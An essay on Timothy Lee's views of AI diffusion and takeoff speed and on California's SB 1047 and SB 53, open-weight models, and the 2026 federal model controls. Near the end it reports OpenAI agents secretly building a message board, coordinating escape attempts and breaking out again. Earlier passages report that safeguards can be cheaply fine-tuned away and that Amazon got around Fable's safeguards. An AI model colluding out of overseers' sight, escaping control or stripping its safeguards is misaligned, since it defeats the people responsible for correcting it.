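*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from invention to wide use in the economy. Self-driving cars show how long it can take. Lee was already impressed by them around 2008, and in an interview with the technology business newsletter Stratechery (2024) he discussed which company would win the market. Waymo, the company he has followed most closely, uses the sixth generation of its driving system in its electric Ojai (Nusca, 2026). By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, but most people still can't hail a self-driving car.

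Safety alone has not been enough to change that. Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that, according to its own safety data, its cars are already making roads safer in the cities it serves. But on November 11, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in a year.

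It isn't clear, though, that this long history is about diffusion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, discussed this with Lee in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if within ten years AI had the mental abilities to survive without people, but that it would not have enough physical bodies. Cotra replied that manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. They aren't very useful, and she suspects this is mainly because of bad brains rather than bad bodies. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars.

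If Cotra is right, Waymo spent most of those years inventing a good enough driver, and a superintelligence could skip that part. Waymo's engineers would probably object, since the company calls multiple types of sensors indispensable and says that cameras alone aren't enough, though human drivers manage with two eyes. Both explanations partly fit the freeway suspension, because a smarter driver would have stayed out of the construction zone but would still need California's permission to be on the road. Even with excellent brains, tens of thousands of robots would be a small workforce next to the more than 12 million people who work in American manufacturing. They could help build more robots, but that requires factories, which take time to build.

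Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the broadest case for slow diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which came out the same month as AI 2027, they argue that the largest economic and social effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. They have since renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology and are expanding the essay into a book. In June 2026 Understanding AI shared a piece from that newsletter on why coding agents have not replaced software engineers and won't. Lee's stated expectation is less definite than theirs.

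History mostly supports doubts about a fast takeoff. Dan Williams notes that electricity and the internet both took decades to change how people live. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little until they rearranged the floor around many small ones. But AI might be able to help redesign a workplace, which a motor can't do, and an AI that works like a remote employee might not need a redesign. It could take over an existing job, with the same email account and deadlines.

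Such a change should show up first in programming. When an OpenAI model beat top human programmers at a world coding competition in July 2026, Understanding AI said human programmers weren't obsolete, "at least not yet".

AI can win a competition without being able to replace a workforce, and Lee would predict this gap. Davidson would predict roughly the same, because he expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the rest of the economy. So the gap can't yet show whether Lee or the forecasters are right.

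### How forecasts changed in 2026

Several of those forecasters shortened their estimates during the year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues began publishing quarterly updates, and in April Kokotajlo (2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than the group had expected. The METR study prompted more revisions. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

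Patel's change of view is more awkward for Lee, because the two agree that intelligence does not automatically bring power. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, and because of what he thinks that progress implies for AI research. He now believes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that it would then squeeze an enormous amount of progress into a single year.

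One of his readers, who uses AI at work every day, replied that he was seeing nothing of the kind. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, partly agreed. He has argued for a year and a half that the models are less productive because they learn poorly, and he thinks it is naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI research being an exception and on the resulting systems fixing the weakness that holds back the current ones. Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, disputes the second assumption. He says that general superintelligence arriving soon after AI research is automated is almost the default story of AI progress, but he doesn't think that it follows.

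In May 2026, Lee discussed the METR curve and whether AI is a normal technology with the writer Robert Wright in the podcast episode *Is the AI Takeoff Starting?* (Wright and Lee, 2026). His most recent statement about pace is from November 2026, when he told Roose that he expects a transition in years rather than months. His "maybe ever" of 2024, which sounds stronger, was about whether AI would set off an explosion in its own abilities, while the 2026 statement was about how long the world would take to change. He could hold both views, although METR's findings have made the older one harder to defend.

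## Should the law restrict the largest AI models?

A government that expected a fast takeoff would have good reason to control the most powerful models early. Someone with Lee's doubts can see the same controls as a heavy burden to accept for protection against an unlikely disaster. Lee made this case in most detail in July 2024, when California was close to passing a safety bill called SB 1047. He worried mainly about the bill's effect on open-weight models.

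### Why companies give models away

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so they can refuse a request, cut off a customer or withdraw a model. A company that publishes its weights permanently loses that control.

Users of an open-weight model can also fine-tune it. A law firm might do this to teach a model how its contracts are written, but fine-tuning can remove safeguards too. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a determined person could remove them from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

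In Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, Lee uses Meta as his example. The company had just released the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the most powerful open-weight model up to that point. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had saved billions by sharing its data center designs, because suppliers then standardized on them, and had benefited from what outsiders built with its free software. Lee thought open-weight models were valuable to startups that can't afford to train their own, to academic researchers, and to anyone who wants to run a model on their own device.

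### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener's bill had passed the California Senate 32 to 1. The version Lee described applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, if that computing was worth more than $100 million.

The developer of such a model would have to protect it from theft during training and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It would need a written safety policy giving "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision. The attorney general could sue a company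 that broke the rules for punitive damages and fines of up to 10% of the cost of training.

Llama 3.1 fell below the line. Meta reported using $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so its share of the threshold was

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{25}}{10^{26}} = 0.38$$

or 38%. A successor trained with about 2.7 times as much computing would cross it, and Lee thought Meta's next generation could easily do so. Meta would then answer for versions of the model that other people had fine-tuned, as well as for its own. It could train the model to refuse to help with cyberattacks or bombs, but it probably couldn't stop a stranger from downloading the weights and undoing that training. Lee thought the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private. A court might read the bill more generously, but he expected Meta's lawyers to advise against betting millions of dollars on that.

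Lee compared this to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would use their trucks to cause critical harm. Anyone can turn a truck into a bomb, so the manufacturers might find it impossible to comply, but banning trucks would be crazy. He expected people to use language models for cyberattacks. But the same models can find weaknesses before an attacker does, and he thought their defensive uses might vastly outweigh the offensive ones. He was unsure whether Meta could use those benefits as a defense in court.

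The comparison works better for hacking than for biological weapons. Defenders can patch software within hours of learning about a flaw, but they can't vaccinate a population that quickly. One truck bomb also does limited damage, while a published model is available to every would-be attacker at once.

Lee's view of SB 1047 depended on how dangerous large models were. One of the bill's sponsors was a group headed by Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who put the chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk in the coming years at 80%. If large models were that dangerous, Lee wrote, the law should regulate them strictly and nobody should give them away. If they weren't, the bill "seems like overkill". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular AI newsletter, told him that if the bill stopped models, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Lee accepted this reasoning for truly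 existential risks but not for "garden-variety" ones. But many risks fall between these two categories, including some that the bill covered. An engineered disease that killed 100,000 people, for example, would not threaten humanity's existence, but few people would call it a garden-variety risk.

### A threshold that might stop mattering

Lee acknowledged that Wiener had listened to his critics. The version of the bill that passed the Senate in May also covered any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024, so it would have applied to more models as methods improved. State officials could also have lowered the threshold. Wiener dropped the clause about performance and added the $100 million minimum, which regulators could not change.

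This reassured supporters of open models, but Lee saw that it might make the law useless to people worried about catastrophe. A model's dangers come from what it can do, and developers keep getting more out of each unit of computing. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a later article about a different California law, says that algorithms have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model that once took $10^{26}$ FLOP with

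$$\frac{10^{26}}{2^{48/16}} = 1.25 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is an eighth of the threshold. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further.

Lee wrote that the bill might never apply to anyone if companies chose to keep costs below $100 million. If costs rose into the hundreds of billions, as Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted, even Zuckerberg might be unable to afford to give models away, with or without a law. Lee thought there was a good chance that costs would end up between those extremes. In that case, the bill could split the market into strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones.

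### Which objections survived the August amendments

The legislature changed the bill again in August, partly at Anthropic's request. Mowshowitz read the whole text for his *Guide to SB 1047*, and he and Brookings describe these changes:

| | July 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
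| Financial penalties | Available for breaking the rules | Only if harm has happened or is imminent |
| Fine-tuned versions | Original developer answers for them | Fine-tuner answers after spending $10 million or more; original developer answers below that |

The $10 million rule would have protected Meta if another large company had rebuilt one of Meta's models. But Lee worried about people stripping out the safeguards, which costs a few dollars, so Meta would still have been responsible for the result.

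The new standard of care helped Meta more. Courts have applied "reasonable care" for centuries, usually by comparing the risk with the burden of avoiding it, which could include losing the benefits of an open release. Meta therefore had a better answer to Lee's question about defensive uses. The final text also exempted harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and counted a harm only if the developer had caused or "materially enabled" it.

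Brookings complains that opponents kept claiming developers would have to guarantee their models' safety, even though, under the earlier text, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Lee's talk of certification and his truck analogy made the July standard sound stricter than it was. But he was right about the shutdown rule. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had argued that it would kill open-source AI because nobody can switch off a model on other people's computers. Lee described the rule as covering only the copies a developer controls, and the August text made this clear. Mowshowitz points out that this solves the developer's legal problem but not the practical one, because nobody will be able to shut down an open model if that ever becomes necessary.

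Supporters also replied to Lee that Meta already faced most of this liability. Nathan Calvin, who defended the bill on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that everyone has a duty to take reasonable care and that existing negligence law might well allow lawsuits if a model caused a catastrophe. Meta had released Llama despite that risk, so the bill might not have deterred it. But the more closely the bill matched existing law, the less protection it added. Mowshowitz answers that the bill's main contribution was openness. Developers would have had to publish their safety plans and test results and submit to a yearly audit, so outsiders could object before anything went wrong.

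Lee's central objection therefore still applied, but with less force. Brookings concedes that the bill would make open releases harder if a jury decided that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless.

### From the veto to SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, which a California Assembly analysis quotes, he refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then appointed a group of experts, including Li. Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

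SB 53 requires major AI companies to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report the most serious safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarizes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, crimes an AI commits autonomously, or loss of control.

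SB 1047 would have held companies liable for catastrophes their models caused, but SB 53 does not, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. A company can therefore publish its weights without taking on the new liability that Lee feared. But enforcement is also weaker. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the experts' own report, in which they wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting what the public knows. Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, which requires outside audits of leading labs, according to CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs*.

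Dean Ball, Lee's former podcast co-host, has proposed another way around the threshold problem. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. A large developer would then stay covered even if it found a cheaper way to train, although a small company that did the same might not be covered.

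Meta closed its best model anyway, releasing Muse Spark, its first proprietary model, in April 2026, according to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. Lee was right that Meta's openness was fragile, but SB 1047 can't have been the cause. His forecast about costs is harder to check because labs seldom publish what they spend on a training run.

Open models have not fallen far behind closed ones, either. AI Central puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones as of June 2026. Many of them are Chinese. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops* that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face. If California had discouraged Meta from publishing its model weights in 2024, startups might have used Qwen instead.

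### Lee and the controls of 2026

The federal government has since gone further than SB 1047 would have. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Lee explained in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* that the order was in effect a ban, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. Amazon had apparently found a way to get around Fable's safeguards and use some of its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a method that worked broadly.

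Two weeks later, OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), Lee concluded that the treatment of Anthropic had become a policy for the whole industry. The government lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models at the end of June, but Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) called what remained "essentially a licensing regime".

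SB 1047 would not have required developers to get permission to release a model. In 2024, Mowshowitz warned the bill's opponents that they would like the next law much less if it followed a disaster, because "a crisis does not typically make good law". Officials, rather than a legislature, later imposed controls after only a scare.

Lee's use of the term "licensing system" doesn't show whether he wants one. He also doesn't appear to have published a position on SB 53 or on whether federal law should override state AI laws. Congress has argued about overriding state laws since 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the research group LawAI. In June 2026, two members of the House, one from each party, released a draft national framework, according to the legal group WLF (2026). In *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (2025), Lee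 asked the more basic question of what it would even mean for policymakers to take human-level AI seriously.

His point about defensive uses has gained support. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help contain an attack in July 2026. Afterward, Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security efforts at Meta, told Lee on AI Summer that attackers already have powerful open models and that restricting American ones only handicaps defenders. That July, OpenAI and Google joined dozens of others in signing a letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic didn't sign, but according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), its chief executive called less capable open models "a public good" and said the company had never called for a ban.

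Other events that summer strengthened the case for regulation. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, described on AI Summer how the company's agents had built a covert message board and spent two months working together on ways to break out. OpenAI's response team missed the board, and the models broke out again within days. Adler's group helped organize a letter from hundreds of AI lab employees calling for a slowdown. Lee answered that society adapts, as it did to deepfakes, and that chief executives already supervise people whose technical work they don't understand. Adler worried that AI would make progress too fast for people to keep up.

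In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal, a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to twenty years. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who supports a ban, told Lee in October that American companies should stop at GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. They could keep serving customers but not do bigger training runs. Lee doubted that a law could define what it was banning. He said that a nuclear bomb either explodes or it doesn't, but AI is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. He expected company lawyers to find ways to advance while obeying the letter of the law.

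In 2024 Lee had expected Meta's lawyers to respond cautiously to a vague law. Both predictions could be right, because Meta had little to lose by keeping a free model private, while a lab that stopped improving its models might lose its business. Limiting the size of training runs would avoid some of the trouble with definitions, since computing is easier to measure than intelligence. But the weakness Lee saw in SB 1047's threshold would remain, because labs would keep learning to get better results from the same amount of computing.

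Lovely also wanted to bar the labs from using coding agents for AI research. Lee was even more skeptical of this, and asked why everyone except OpenAI and Anthropic should be allowed to use them. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could answer that recursive self-improvement would be most likely to start at those two companies.
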